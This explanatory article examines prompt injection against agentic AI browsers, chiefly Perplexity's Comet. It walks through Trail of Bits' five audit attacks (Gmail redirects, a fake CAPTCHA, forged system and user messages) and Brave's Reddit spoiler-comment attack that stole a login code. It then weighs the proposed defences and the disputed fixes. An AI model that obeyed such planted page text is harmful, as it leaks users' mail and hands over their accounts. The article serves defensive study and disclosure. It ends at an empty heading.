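# Prompt injection in AI browsers from smaller companies: what Comet, Dia, Opera Neon and others promised, and what researchers broke

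## What is an agentic browser, and how can a web page give it orders?

An agentic browser is a web browser whose built-in AI assistant can open pages, click, type and send data for the user. If the user asks for a flight next Friday, the assistant can search, compare and book, often on sites where the user is already logged in. Several smaller companies released agentic browsers in 2025, including Comet from the AI search company Perplexity, Dia from The Browser Company of New York, Neon from the Norwegian browser maker Opera, and Fellou from the startup of the same name.

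Agentic browsers face an attack called indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in something the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment under a post, and the assistant obeys them as if the user had typed them. Researchers call the planted text or image the payload. Because the assistant works inside the user's accounts, a successful payload can reach most of what the user can.

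### From a request to a model prompt

A large language model (LLM), a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and produces more of them, decides what the assistant does. The browser's software assembles the model's input, called the prompt, at every step. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) reconstructs the usual method from published papers and the code of Browser Use, a popular open-source browser agent. The prompt contains the agent's role, the task, the current state of the page and the context from earlier steps. It also lists the functions the model may call to go to an address, extract content from a page, type into a field or submit a form. The model replies in a fixed format that names one or more of these functions. The software carries them out, puts the resulting page into the next prompt, and repeats until the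 task is done.

The software usually reads a page by extracting text and structure from the document object model, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. Alternatively, a vision model identifies buttons and paragraphs in the rendered page. The first method can pick up text that human visitors don't notice, such as white letters on a white background.

When a user asks for a summary of a page, the prompt may contain a few words from the user and several thousand from strangers. Early products did little to separate the two. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Both work for Brave, a rival browser maker that was building its own agent. *AI Browser*, a blog page by the security vendor Seraphic Security, describes the same pattern in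 Fellou, which sent visible page text to the model together with the user's query.

A vendor can do better than that, for instance by labelling the page text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. The labels help, but they don't reliably stop prompt injection. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions wherever they find them, and that the user's request and the page text end up in one sequence of tokens. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has a single input, so the labels are only more tokens, and the model follows them with some probability, which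 means the same attack can fail on one attempt and work on the next.

Willison also distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user tricks a model into producing something its vendor forbids.

Even a low success rate matters because attackers can easily repeat an attack. If a payload works once in a hundred times and a thousand people ask their assistants to summarise the page, the attack succeeds against about ten of them. This is why Willison argues that a defence which stops 99% of attacks still fails by the standards of application security.

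Models have improved since Willison first made the argument. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code, its programming agent. The firm Trajectory Labs ran the test for Anthropic with an automatic check on the agent's actions switched on. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison said that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but he asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted the safeguard could stop. Because the result reflects the model and the check together, it is weak evidence about a browser assistant that lacks such a check.

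### A constructed attack

Chaikin and Sahib divide the attack into four steps: setup, trigger, injection and exploit. Suppose Anna has her webmail open in one tab and a hotel's page on a booking site in another.

The attacker posts a guest review of the hotel. Most of it is ordinary praise, and the rest addresses any AI assistant that reads it. The attacker does not need to own or break into the booking site, because the site publishes reviews from anyone.

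Anna triggers the attack when she asks the assistant to summarise the reviews. She has done nothing careless, and she may never scroll down far enough to see the attacker's review.

The injection happens when the browser copies the reviews into the prompt alongside her request. Some sentences in the reviews are worded as instructions, and the model treats them as part of that request.

In the exploit, the model calls the same functions it would use for a legitimate task. It opens the webmail tab and reads a message. Then it requests an address on the attacker's server, with the text of the message added to the end. Anna still gets her summary, but the attacker now has the message, because web servers routinely log the addresses that visitors request.

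In Chaikin and Sahib's similar demonstration against Comet, a Reddit comment led to control of the user's Perplexity account, with no input from the user after the first click. They proposed four safeguards that could also apply to Anna's case. The browser could mark the reviews as untrusted when it builds the prompt. A separate check could compare each proposed action with the request, since summarising hotel reviews doesn't require opening a mailbox. The browser could ask Anna for confirmation before accessing her mail. Or it could keep agentic functions out of ordinary browsing, so that a summary tool could not open another tab.

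### What the same-origin policy checks

Browsers have kept websites apart since the 1990s with a rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, and code from one origin may not read data from another. Without this rule, a script on the booking site could use Anna's open mail session to read her inbox. A site can grant exceptions for its own data through cross-origin resource sharing, but a mail provider has no reason to grant one to a booking site.

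The policy governs code that a page runs, but the attacker's review is plain text, which the booking site displays like any other review. The assistant is part of the browser and works with Anna's own access, so when it opens the mailbox, the mail provider receives a normal request from her logged-in session. When it goes to the attacker's address, the browser is simply navigating to a page, which the policy has never restricted. The message travels from one site to the other through the model's prompt, where the browser doesn't check origins.

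The same-origin policy compares the source of running code with the source of the data it tries to access. It does not check where the assistant's instructions come from. That is why Chaikin and Sahib call the policy and its companion mechanism "effectively useless" against this attack, although both still protect against hostile scripts.

### The lethal trifecta

Anna lost her message because the AI system had access to private data, took in untrusted content (anything the user did not write), and could communicate with the outside world. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Any AI system that combines all three can leak data, and he listed cases at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others going back to 2023.

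A browser assistant has all three by default. It has access to private data because people stay logged in to their mail, shops and work accounts. Dia's chatbot can summarise emails and assemble a morning brief from calendars and inboxes, according to Engadget's *The Browser Company is officially killing Arc on December 22*. On iPhones, Comet's agent works in a virtual browser in the cloud, as Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet* describes. With the user's permission, the app sends that browser the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, so the session moves to the cloud too. The untrusted content is the web itself. The assistant can communicate with the outside by opening an address, submitting a form, posting a reply or loading an image.

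Willison's remedy is to remove one of the three, and he considers the outward channel the easiest to cut. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says the setting does not keep injected instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. Limiting requests is more disruptive for a browser, because its basic function is to fetch whatever address the user needs. A vendor can restrict which addresses the assistant may open by itself, but the protection then depends heavily on how many exceptions the rule allows.

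The trifecta is a test for data leaks only. An assistant that reads a hostile page and can click buttons may also place an order, delete files or post under the user's name without any private data leaving the browser. A vendor that blocks every way of sending data out prevents theft, but a hostile page can still steer the assistant.

### The products and their owners

The following table gives the four browsers from smaller firms that recur in the injection research of 2025 and 2026.

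| Browser | Owner | Launch | Who may use it | Whose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | July 2025 for top-tier subscribers; October 2025 for everyone | Anyone may install it; browser control has needed credits since September 2026 | A choice that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models |
| Dia | The Browser Company, part of Atlassian | June 2025 for users of its older browser, Arc; October 2025 for newer Macs | Free without AI; AI plans from $10 a month (November 2026) | Outside providers |
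| Opera Neon | Opera | October 2025 for a closed group; December 2025 for any subscriber | Anyone may install it; AI functions cost €19.90 a month (September 2026) | Mainly OpenAI and Google |
| Fellou | Fellou | April 2025 | Free core functions, paid extras (2025) | Unclear |

Fewer people can run these agents than can install the browsers. Cloudwards' *The Race for Agentic AI Browsing* recorded the first, restricted releases of Dia and Comet in the summer of 2025. Perplexity dropped the subscription requirement for Comet that October, but *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that it now requires "Computer credits" for browser control, which has annoyed paying Pro customers. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported at the end of November that the company also faces a class action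 over Comet. The case concerns whether a browsing-history setting works, not prompt injection.

Atlassian, which makes the workplace software Jira, agreed in 2025 to buy Dia's maker, The Browser Company, for about $610 million in cash, according to BetaNews' *Atlassian moves into AI browsers with $610 million purchase*. DonanımHaber's *Safari'nin baş tasarımcısı Apple'dan ayrıldı* dates Dia's release for Macs with M1 or later chips to October 2025, and a Windows 11 version has followed. The Browser Company will shut down its Arc browser on 22 December 2026 and move its engineering and security effort to Dia, as Geo.tv's *Arc Browser is shutting down* (2026) reported. Dia's free plan has no AI functions, according to Playtech's *Browserul care bate Google Chrome la propriul joc*, so it has no assistant for a web page to hijack.

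Much the same holds for Neon without a subscription. Opera (2025) presents the browser as a testing ground for people who want AI technology before it goes mainstream, and says the closed phase began on 2 October 2025. The current terms appear in Zick (2017), *Opera Neon Download*, a page that the German site WinFuture updated in September 2026. Fellou claimed in its own press release that it had more than a million users within months of its April 2025 launch. Fellou's *World's First Spatial Agentic Browser That Works While You Rest* describes its mix of free and paid functions.

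At least three of the four firms rely on models from outside suppliers, as the last column of the table shows. Punto Informatico lists GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the options in Comet for iPhone. According to AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon*, Opera told its users that its main providers for Neon are OpenAI and Google. Part of these browsers' resistance to injection therefore comes from the supplier's model. The firms themselves control the software around it, which determines how the browser builds the prompt, which tabs the assistant may read, and when it must stop and ask.

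Two other products come up in the literature. Browser Use is a toolkit for developers, not a consumer browser. Mudryi and colleagues showed that a hostile page could make it give up login credentials, and their work led to an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Atlas, OpenAI's agentic browser, is the obvious comparison from a large laboratory, though OpenAI closed it in 2026 in favour of a browser inside the ChatGPT app.

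### How researchers report a flaw

Most of what the public knows about these weaknesses comes from outsiders. The AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents hosted at MIT, is current as of 31 December 2025, according to its *Further Details*. It lists reporting or bounty programmes for both Comet and Neon, but "None found" for third-party testing of either.

Outside researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, normally with a proof of concept, which is a harmless working demonstration. The vendor confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the researcher tests again, then publishes on an agreed date or after giving notice. The delay avoids giving criminals the method before users have any protection, and publication informs users and keeps pressure on the vendor. In the Comet case, Brave published 26 days after its first report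 and gave Perplexity a week's notice. Researchers often include a dated timeline in the published account. If the two sides later disagree, the timeline is one of the few records of who knew what, though one of the parties wrote it.

A vendor with a bug bounty programme offers to pay outsiders who report flaws, sometimes through a platform such as Bugcrowd, which a researcher used to report an injection flaw in Neon. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications, who called the company's own programme "pretty robust". Each programme has rules about which flaws qualify, so a vendor may refuse to pay for a real flaw. Willison gives two examples from large companies. Anthropic paid nothing for a data leak that the researcher Ayush Paul demonstrated in Claude in 2026, saying its staff had already found the problem,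 and then fixed it. Google listed data theft through injection in Antigravity, its programming tool, as a known issue, which made reports of it ineligible for a reward.

Injection fits this system badly at the second test, when the researcher checks the fix. With a conventional bug, the programmer corrects the faulty code and the researcher can confirm that the old attack fails for good. With injection, the vendor may have blocked the wording used in the demonstration but not other wordings, and a single failed attempt may be luck. "Fixed" can therefore mean either that one particular attack no longer works or that the browser has closed the route the attack used. A vendor and a researcher can disagree about whether a flaw is fixed, each correct by their own definition, while users remain exposed.

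## What did Perplexity know about injection before it launched Comet?

In April 2025, about three months before Comet's launch, Perplexity hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to attack the browser's AI features. The auditors built five working attacks. In each one, a user asked the assistant to summarise a web page, and the user's Gmail messages were sent to a server the auditors controlled. Trail of Bits published its account of the work, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, on 20 February 2026, seven months after the launch.

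Perplexity therefore knew before the launch that a hostile page could steal a user's private email when the user asked for a summary. There is much less evidence of how far it had solved the problem by then.

### The auditors' map of Comet

A threat model maps which parts of a system trust one another, how data moves between them and where an attacker could interfere. Trail of Bits made one for Comet using its own method, TRAIL, and divided the browser into two trust zones. The first is the user's machine, which holds the browser profile, cookies and browsing data, and the second is Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions.

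The assistant's tools carry data between the two zones. The auditors name tools that fetch the content of a URL, control the browser and search the browsing history. To find an article a user read last week, the history tool has to send part of her history to the session on the servers. To book her a table, the session sends commands to her browser, which carries them out with her cookies. An attacker who takes over the assistant can use the same tools to take private data out of a logged-in account or to act in the user's name.

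The cookies that open a user's mailbox are on the user's machine, so a request straight from Perplexity's servers would normally get no further than Gmail's sign-in page. Trail of Bits does not list which tool each attack used, but to read mail, the attacks must have used the logged-in session in the user's own browser.

### Four ways to make the assistant obey

In every test, the auditors assumed that the user had asked for a summary of the page. The assistant often followed instructions on the page about how to summarise it. It was also more likely to obey an instruction that posed as a security measure, such as a CAPTCHA, which checks that a visitor is human. In two other techniques, the auditors formatted text on the page to look like a message from the user or like system instructions, which normally come from the vendor. The assistant often acted on both.

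The forgeries work because the model reads a single sequence of tokens, as described earlier, and an attacker can imitate whatever signs it uses to tell who wrote what. They would be much less effective if the browser reliably marked page text as page text.

That remedy would probably do less against the other two techniques, which don't depend on a false source. Real articles continue on a second page and real sites put checks in front of their content, so an assistant that ignored every such notice would fail at ordinary browsing. To resist these attacks, it has to judge whether a step makes sense for the task, even when it knows the instruction came from the page.

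### The redirect to Gmail

Four of the five attacks relied on a redirect, where a server sends the browser to a different address from the one it requested. Browsers normally follow redirects without asking the user. Sites use them routinely, for instance when a page has moved.

The simplest attack used only summarisation instructions. The auditors published a page whose content was supposedly split into three fragments on the same site. To summarise it, the assistant was told to fetch all three, then combine them by opening another page with their text in its address. The first fragment's address redirected to Gmail. Because the user was logged in, Gmail returned her mail, which the assistant treated as part of the article. When it opened the combining page, it sent the mail to the auditors' server.

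The assistant had no obvious reason to refuse any of these steps. It requested a numbered page on the site the user was already reading, and the sensitive address appeared only in the server's reply. A filter that searched the page for suspicious references to email could find nothing. The missing check was a comparison, on arrival, between the site the assistant requested and the site it reached, so that the browser could stop when they differ. This rule would also interrupt many legitimate logins and payments, which redirect between sites. The browser could reduce these interruptions by stopping only when the redirect leads into an account unrelated to the task.

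The fake CAPTCHA used the same trick with a different cover story. The auditors' page had a fake abuse-prevention system that required the assistant to visit a detection page and copy all its text for verification. The detection page redirected to Gmail, and the assistant copied the mail and submitted it. The auditors also added assurances that the site would discard the data at once, and a threat to lock the visitor out for a day. These passages addressed reasons a cautious model might refuse. Trail of Bits does not report whether the attack would have worked without them.

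A third attack combined a fake system message with a fake security check. The message announced a new policy requiring the assistant to have pages validated before summarising them. The assistant encoded the contents of the current page and of a "notice" page, which again led to Gmail, and sent both to the auditors' validator. The validator stored the mail and replied that the content was safe. AI Agent Index's *Comet* notes that the browser's sidebar displays a trace of the agent's actions, so an attentive user would have had some chance of noticing an attack, but in this case might have seen only what looked like a successful security check.

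### A forged permission

The attack that impersonated the user needed two pages and no redirect. The auditors put a fake message on the first page, in which the user appeared to apologise for asking about the wrong page, send the assistant to another one, and give it permission to share personal information with that site. The second page contained summarisation instructions that led the assistant to Gmail, where it collected the mail, and then to an address the auditors controlled.

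Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to a system to gain greater rights. Conventional software keeps a record of those rights, which the intruder has to alter or bypass. In Comet, a sentence in the prompt was enough to gain them. If the browser kept permissions outside the prompt and changed them only when the user clicked, a web page could not give itself permission by claiming to be the user.

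### The attack that needed its typing errors

The remaining attack was a variant of the fragments page. The auditors wrapped the instructions in a fake system warning that the assistant risked being shut down if it failed at the task. They accidentally misspelled three words in their first draft. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. The auditors concluded that the attack worked only with the errors, which they called surprising but did not explain.

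They also don't say how many times they ran each version, and a handful of attempts would leave some doubt about how strict the dependence was. The warning didn't give an attacker anything new, because the plain fragments page already worked without it.

The assistant had some ability to recognise a fake system message, but it failed to do so after a change that a human reader would hardly notice. A tester who had typed more carefully would have wrongly recorded that Comet resisted this kind of warning. It is therefore risky to count a model's refusal of one version of an attack as a defence against that attack.

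### What the auditors recommended

The published account ends with five recommendations for any company that builds AI into a product. Before release, companies should map trust boundaries and data flows with a method that covers risks specific to AI. They should treat system instructions, user input and external content as three levels of trust with separate validation rules. They should keep a library of injection techniques, including multi-stage attacks, and regularly test the product against it rather than rely on the model's training or a content filter to stop a determined attacker. They should give the agent only the permissions its core function requires. Finally, they should validate, clean and monitor what the AI reads as they would any other untrusted input.

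The advice on permissions is the hardest for a browser company to follow. Trail of Bits says that an AI that doesn't need to browse the internet, send emails or open the user's files should not be able to. Comet's assistant was built to browse and send emails. Perplexity could not remove its access to mail without removing much of what it was selling, but it could have limited the assistant's access for each task. None of the five attacks would have reached Gmail if a request for a summary had given the assistant access only to the open page and, at most, other pages on the same site.

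In March 2026, Perplexity released a managed version of Comet for businesses. Its administrators can restrict what the agent does, block domains and require approvals, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity launches Comet Enterprise with advanced security* (2026). Private users have no administrator to set these controls.

### What Perplexity told the public

Comet reached outside testers soon after the audit. The first beta, for Macs with Apple's own chips, came out in May 2025, and a Windows beta followed in June (Johnivan, 2025, *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’*). On 9 July Perplexity released the browser to subscribers of its $200-a-month Max plan and some people on a waiting list.

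BGR's *Perplexity launches AI-powered Comet browser* (2025) quotes the company's website, which invited users to have the assistant "summarize, shop, schedule, or send" on any site and to save hours by letting it analyse their inbox. This required wide access. PPC Land listed permission to view the screen, send emails, read contacts and change calendar events, and heise online's *Perplexity's own browser "Comet" with integrated AI agents now available* reported that users of Gmail or Google Calendar had to give the assistant access to their complete Google profile. Perplexity was therefore promoting both page summaries and inbox access, the two functions that the auditors had combined in every one of their attacks.

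Perplexity's assurances at launch concerned privacy. The company said that Comet stores data locally and does not train its models on personal information, as Quartz's *Nvidia-backed Perplexity takes on Google with a new AI-powered browser* reported. The Jerusalem Post printed the same claim as fact. Johnivan went further and recommended the browser to people who value anonymity. BGR was more sceptical, noting that none of the three values on the website mentioned privacy and that Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, had said in April that he wanted a browser partly to learn more about users and show them advertisements. None of these reports mentions a statement by Perplexity about instructions hidden in web pages.

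Local storage would not have stopped any of the auditors' attacks. It limits what Perplexity keeps on its own servers, but it does not prevent the assistant from opening the mailbox and sending its contents away. The local-storage claim also needs qualifying, because the threat model places chat and agent sessions on Perplexity's servers. Whatever the assistant reads during a task can pass through those servers, even if the history and cookies stay on the user's device.

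Perplexity also advertised "enterprise-grade security". Tom's Hardware quoted the phrase in *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, beside the findings of Brave and another security firm, and called such language a warning sign in itself. Tom's Hardware does not say when Perplexity wrote the sentence it quoted, which may not date from the July launch. The sentence is about how businesses use the internet, so it better fits the release for Enterprise Pro customers, Perplexity's business subscribers, which TestingCatalog dates to August 2025. If so, Perplexity was using the phrase after Brave had reported its attack on 25 July, and not only after the April audit.

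Perplexity did make concrete commitments about how it stores data and who may see it. Geekflare's *Comet Is Now Available for Enterprise Pro Subscribers* lists a SOC 2 Type II certification, for which an outside auditor examines a firm's controls over customer data during a period of time. It also lists encryption, administrator controls, and compliance with the European Union's data protection law and with HIPAA, the American health information law. A firm can meet all of these commitments while its assistant still follows a stranger's instructions on a web page, because the data then leaves through the user's own authorised session.

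### Had Perplexity closed the gaps?

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the published audit that the work "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". He adds that the company now draws on the auditors' method in its continuing tests. In the statement, he does not define the gaps or make clear whether "launch" means the beta in May or the release in July.

Sixteen days after the July release, Brave reported that a page could still take over Comet's assistant when the user asked for a summary. As in the audit, the assistant went into the user's Gmail. Brave had hidden its instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, so the attacker needed no website of their own and no redirect. Following those instructions, the assistant fetched a one-time login code from Gmail and posted it in a public reply. If Perplexity had responded to the audit by blocking suspicious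 redirects, or requests that carry long texts to unknown servers, it would still have missed Brave's attack.

Polley's statement may therefore be narrowly accurate, since Perplexity may have stopped all five of the auditors' attacks before July. But text on a page could still make the assistant open the mailbox during a summary. Brave, a competitor, reported this flaw, and Perplexity acknowledged it two days later.

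Brave blamed the flaw on Comet's failure to separate page text from the user's instructions, a separation that the auditors at Trail of Bits recommend. Comet's code is closed, so Brave's researchers presumably inferred this from the browser's behaviour. Perplexity may have added some separation by July that the model ignored. Trail of Bits addresses its recommendations to companies in general and does not say whether it gave Perplexity the same advice in April 2025.

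The public account lacks several facts that would settle the matter. Consultancies often follow an audit with a fix review, in which they repeat each attack on the repaired product. Trail of Bits mentions no such review for Comet and doesn't say which of the five attacks anyone tried again. For the repairs, it refers readers to a blog post and a research paper by Perplexity, but Perplexity developed its layered defence against injection later. Trail of Bits also doesn't name the model that Comet used in April, and it describes the attacks' success with words such as "often" and "more likely" instead of giving rates. If an attack stopped working between April and July, the cause might have been a new check, a different model or chance.

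The audit's findings deserve more trust than Perplexity's claim that it closed the gaps. A consultancy has little reason to invent flaws in a paying client's product, and Perplexity's security lead endorsed the findings. Only Perplexity says the gaps were closed, and Brave's report gives good reason to read that claim narrowly.

Users could not weigh any of this in the summer of 2025. The audit was still unpublished at the end of that year, when it was eight months old and the AI Agent Index recorded no third-party testing of Comet. Perplexity had a fair reason to keep the details private, since publishing working attacks before the fixes were secure would have put its customers at risk. But it could have told them, without describing the attacks, that asking for a summary of an untrusted page might expose their email.

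## Did Perplexity fix the flaw that Brave reported in Comet?

Perplexity blocked the attack that Brave had demonstrated within 19 days of the first report. But shortly after Brave published the details, its researchers found that Comet was still vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Perplexity maintains that it fixed the vulnerability. The two firms were probably talking about different things, because blocking one demonstrated attack is much easier than stopping text on a page from steering the assistant.

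### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

Chaikin and Sahib began by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. Comet's assistant read the covered text. Sites like Reddit have long filtered code out of comments so that a stranger's comment cannot run a script in another visitor's browser. This comment contained only sentences, so the filter had nothing to remove.

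The user then clicked Comet's button for summarising the page and did nothing else. Protection against online fraud often depends on the victim noticing something odd, such as a misspelt address or a site that asks for a password it shouldn't need. She saw an ordinary Reddit thread and a button supplied by her browser's maker.

The assistant followed the hidden instructions, opened the user's account page at Perplexity and copied her email address. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit from reading that page, but it does not restrict an assistant that opens the page with the user's cookies.

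To get into the user's account, the attacker needed her email address and a one-time login code that Perplexity would send to it. She was already logged in, so the normal login page would probably have taken her straight to her account. The instructions therefore directed the assistant to Perplexity's web address with a dot added at the end. The internet's naming system allows the final dot, and both addresses lead to the same place. But the browser treats them as separate sites, so it did not send her login cookie to the dotted address, and Perplexity's server treated her as logged out. The assistant entered her email address, and Perplexity sent the code.

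Browsers keep sites apart so that one site cannot use another's cookies. In this step, that separation worked as designed and helped the attacker.

The assistant then opened Gmail and read the code. A code sent by email protects an account only if nobody else can read the owner's mailbox. The user had already logged in to Gmail, so Google's login checks did not stop the assistant. The assistant had also reached Gmail in Trail of Bits' April audit.

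Finally, the assistant posted the email address and the code as a reply to the original comment. Because the data went to Reddit, it avoided both the warnings browsers show for known malicious sites and the blocks company networks often place on unfamiliar ones. Sites also commonly check that a submitted form comes from one of their own pages, which stops a hostile site from posting in a visitor's name. The reply passed that check because the assistant wrote it on Reddit, in the user's session. The attacker only had to open the thread to read the code, which was visible to everyone else there as well.

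Brave says the attacker could use the address and the code to take over the user's Perplexity account. This implies that Perplexity would accept the code from a computer other than the one that requested it. Tying each code to the requesting browser would have protected the account at this point, although the assistant would still have been reading a stranger's instructions and the user's mail.

Some press coverage went beyond what Brave demonstrated. Brave showed the theft of an email address and a login code, and named banks and saved passwords as other possible targets. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data* presented access to banking data as one of the scenarios Brave had shown. Malwarebytes' *AI browsers could leave users penniless* (2025) quoted a user on X who warned that people could lose their savings by scrolling through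 Reddit, but the attack Brave showed required the user to ask for a summary. Brave did not claim that anyone had used the attack against real users.

Even without the embellishment, the result was serious, because the assistant took data from two accounts unrelated to the page the user was reading.

### Where Brave's four safeguards would have acted

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four safeguards, each of which would have acted at a different point in this attack. The first to act would have been the isolation of agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. They asked whether a browser needs to be able to open a user's email account when she only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. If the summary button had started a tool that could only read the open page, the hidden comment could at worst have spoiled the summary, even if the model had treated the comment as a genuine instruction.

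Isolation does little to protect people who want more than a summary. To have the assistant answer someone in the same thread, a user has to switch to the agentic mode, where the assistant reads the hidden comment with all its tools available. Brave also wants the two modes to be clearly different, so that nobody enters the agentic mode by accident.

Brave also wants the browser to separate the user's instructions from the page's contents when it assembles the prompt, and always to treat those contents as untrusted. If the model had treated the comment only as text to summarise, it would not have opened the account page.

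Willison answered this proposal with "If only it were that easy!" He wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet convincingly shown how a model could distinguish the two kinds of text. He also said that Brave should be careful about criticizing others, since it was building an agent of its own. He strongly expected that no one could build an agentic browser extension safely.

Brave appears to have changed its wording afterwards. In the passage Willison quoted, the browser should separate the user's request from the page's content when sending them to "the model". Brave's page now says "the backend" instead, meaning the vendor's servers, and goes on to warn that once the model has received both, its output is potentially unsafe. On this reading, the separation mainly helps the rest of the software identify which text to distrust, and the real protection has to come after the model has answered.

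Sahib said on Hacker News that Brave knew of CaMeL, a research design that Willison considers a credible approach. In CaMeL, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and ordinary software controls where the data may go. A plan for summarising a Reddit thread would contain no step that opens a mailbox, and a comment in the thread could not add one. The design is harder to apply to open-ended browsing, where the right next step often depends on what the page says.

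Brave's third safeguard is an independent check of each action the model proposes against what the user asked for. In the demonstration, this check could first have stopped the assistant when it tried to open the Perplexity account page, before it had read anything private, because summarizing a page never requires opening an account page or logging in again. The check is harder when the request is broader. Sorting out a late delivery, for example, may well involve reading the user's mail and logging in to a shop. If a second model does the check and reads the same page, the same comment may fool it, so it is safer to show the second model only the request and the proposed action.

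The remaining safeguard is user confirmation. Brave says the assistant should always ask the user immediately before sending an email, for example, and should never click past a browser's warning about an insecure connection by itself.

The assistant sent no email in the Reddit attack, so a rule that required confirmation only for email would have let it post the code. Brave's rule covers any task that affects security or privacy, and a browser that followed it would have had reason to ask the user before logging in, opening the mailbox or replying publicly. Asking just before the reply would still have been early enough, because the attacker did not have the code until then. Confirmation relies on the user reading the request. Someone who wanted a summary has a good reason to refuse a login request, but she may not look closely if she approves a dozen such requests every day.

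Perplexity could therefore have stopped this particular attack without solving the problem Willison describes, by using isolation or a strict check on actions, though either would have made Comet somewhat less convenient.

### The fixes and the retests

The dates come from the timeline in Brave's article, apart from the last, which follows from the pages that cited Brave's update.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
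|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave tests again, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives Perplexity a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test indicates that Perplexity has patched the flaw |
| 20 August | Brave publishes the details |
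| By 25 August | Brave adds that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated" this kind of attack, and reports it again |

Perplexity made its first fix two days after Brave's report. Brave does not date the second fix, which must have come between 28 July and 13 August. Malwarebytes counted two attempts and wrote on 25 August that the problem remained.

Brave gave notice of publication two days before its final test, so it set the date before it knew whether the second fix worked. When it published, its latest result suggested that the fix worked. After a later finding, Brave no longer believed that Perplexity had fully stopped attacks of this kind. By then anyone could read how the attack worked, so Comet's users were worse off for a time than if Brave had waited.

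News reports disagreed about whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* reported that it had, and described the events of 28 July as a more complete fix, but Brave found that day that the first fix was inadequate. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* reported that Brave considered the issue not fully resolved. The most likely explanation is that Thurrott read Brave's article before it was updated and The Decoder read it afterward.

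Several outlets also misdated Brave's first report to Perplexity. SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data* and Digital Watch both dated it to 11 August, the day Brave gave notice of publication, and PPC Land dated it to 20 August. These errors wrongly suggest that Brave gave Perplexity nine days or none before publishing, when it had given almost four weeks.

Few people were at risk in August, because Comet was still limited to paying customers and some people from the waiting list. Tom's Hardware criticized Perplexity for exposing the people who had paid. Perplexity opened the browser to everyone on 2 October, about six weeks after Brave's update.

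### What each side meant by the vulnerability

Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communications, told the technology site CNET that "this vulnerability is fixed" and that "we worked directly with Brave to identify and repair it," as quoted by SQ Magazine. His account of the repair agrees with Brave's timeline, in which Brave twice tested Perplexity's work and sent further details. But Brave's researchers found the flaw by themselves, so "identify" overstates Perplexity's part.

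SQ Magazine and Digital Watch both place the statement after Brave's publication. Neither makes clear whether Dwyer was responding to the original article, in which Brave said that the flaw appeared to be patched, or to the update. He was therefore either repeating what Brave had reported or contradicting it.

Even then, the two claims could both be true. Dwyer said that "this vulnerability" was fixed, and Brave said that Perplexity had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack" described in the article. Perplexity could have made the demonstration fail with a small change, such as blocking wording like Brave's, leaving out text behind spoiler tags, or redirecting the dotted address to the normal one, where the assistant would have found the user already logged in and would not have triggered a new code. After any of these changes, an attacker could still have tried to make the assistant copy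 a private email into a Reddit reply, without needing a login code. Keeping the assistant out of the mailbox during summaries would have blocked far more attacks. Dwyer did not say in the statement which kind of change the company made, and PPC Land noted that Perplexity published no list of the flaws it had addressed and the structural problems that remained.

Brave also used the word "vulnerability" loosely. At the start of its article, it described the vulnerability as Comet passing page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Fixing that would have required Perplexity to change how the browser builds its prompt, or at least how it treats the model's output. In its timeline entry for 13 August, Brave wrote that the vulnerability "appears to be patched", but its test could only have shown that the attacks it tried no longer worked. Comet's code was closed,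 so Brave could not check whether the prompt had changed.

Perplexity's claim is credible for the original demonstration, because Brave's own test on 13 August supported it even though Brave is a competitor with an interest in showing that Comet is unsafe. For the wider kind of attack, the evidence favours Brave, whose researchers had just reported a successful patch and had little reason to invent a failure days later. But that evidence is thin. In its two-sentence update, Brave doesn't explain what the researchers changed in the new test, how often it succeeded, or whether the assistant still reached the mailbox. "Not fully mitigated" could describe an attack that worked almost every time or only occasionally.

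### The record since August 2025

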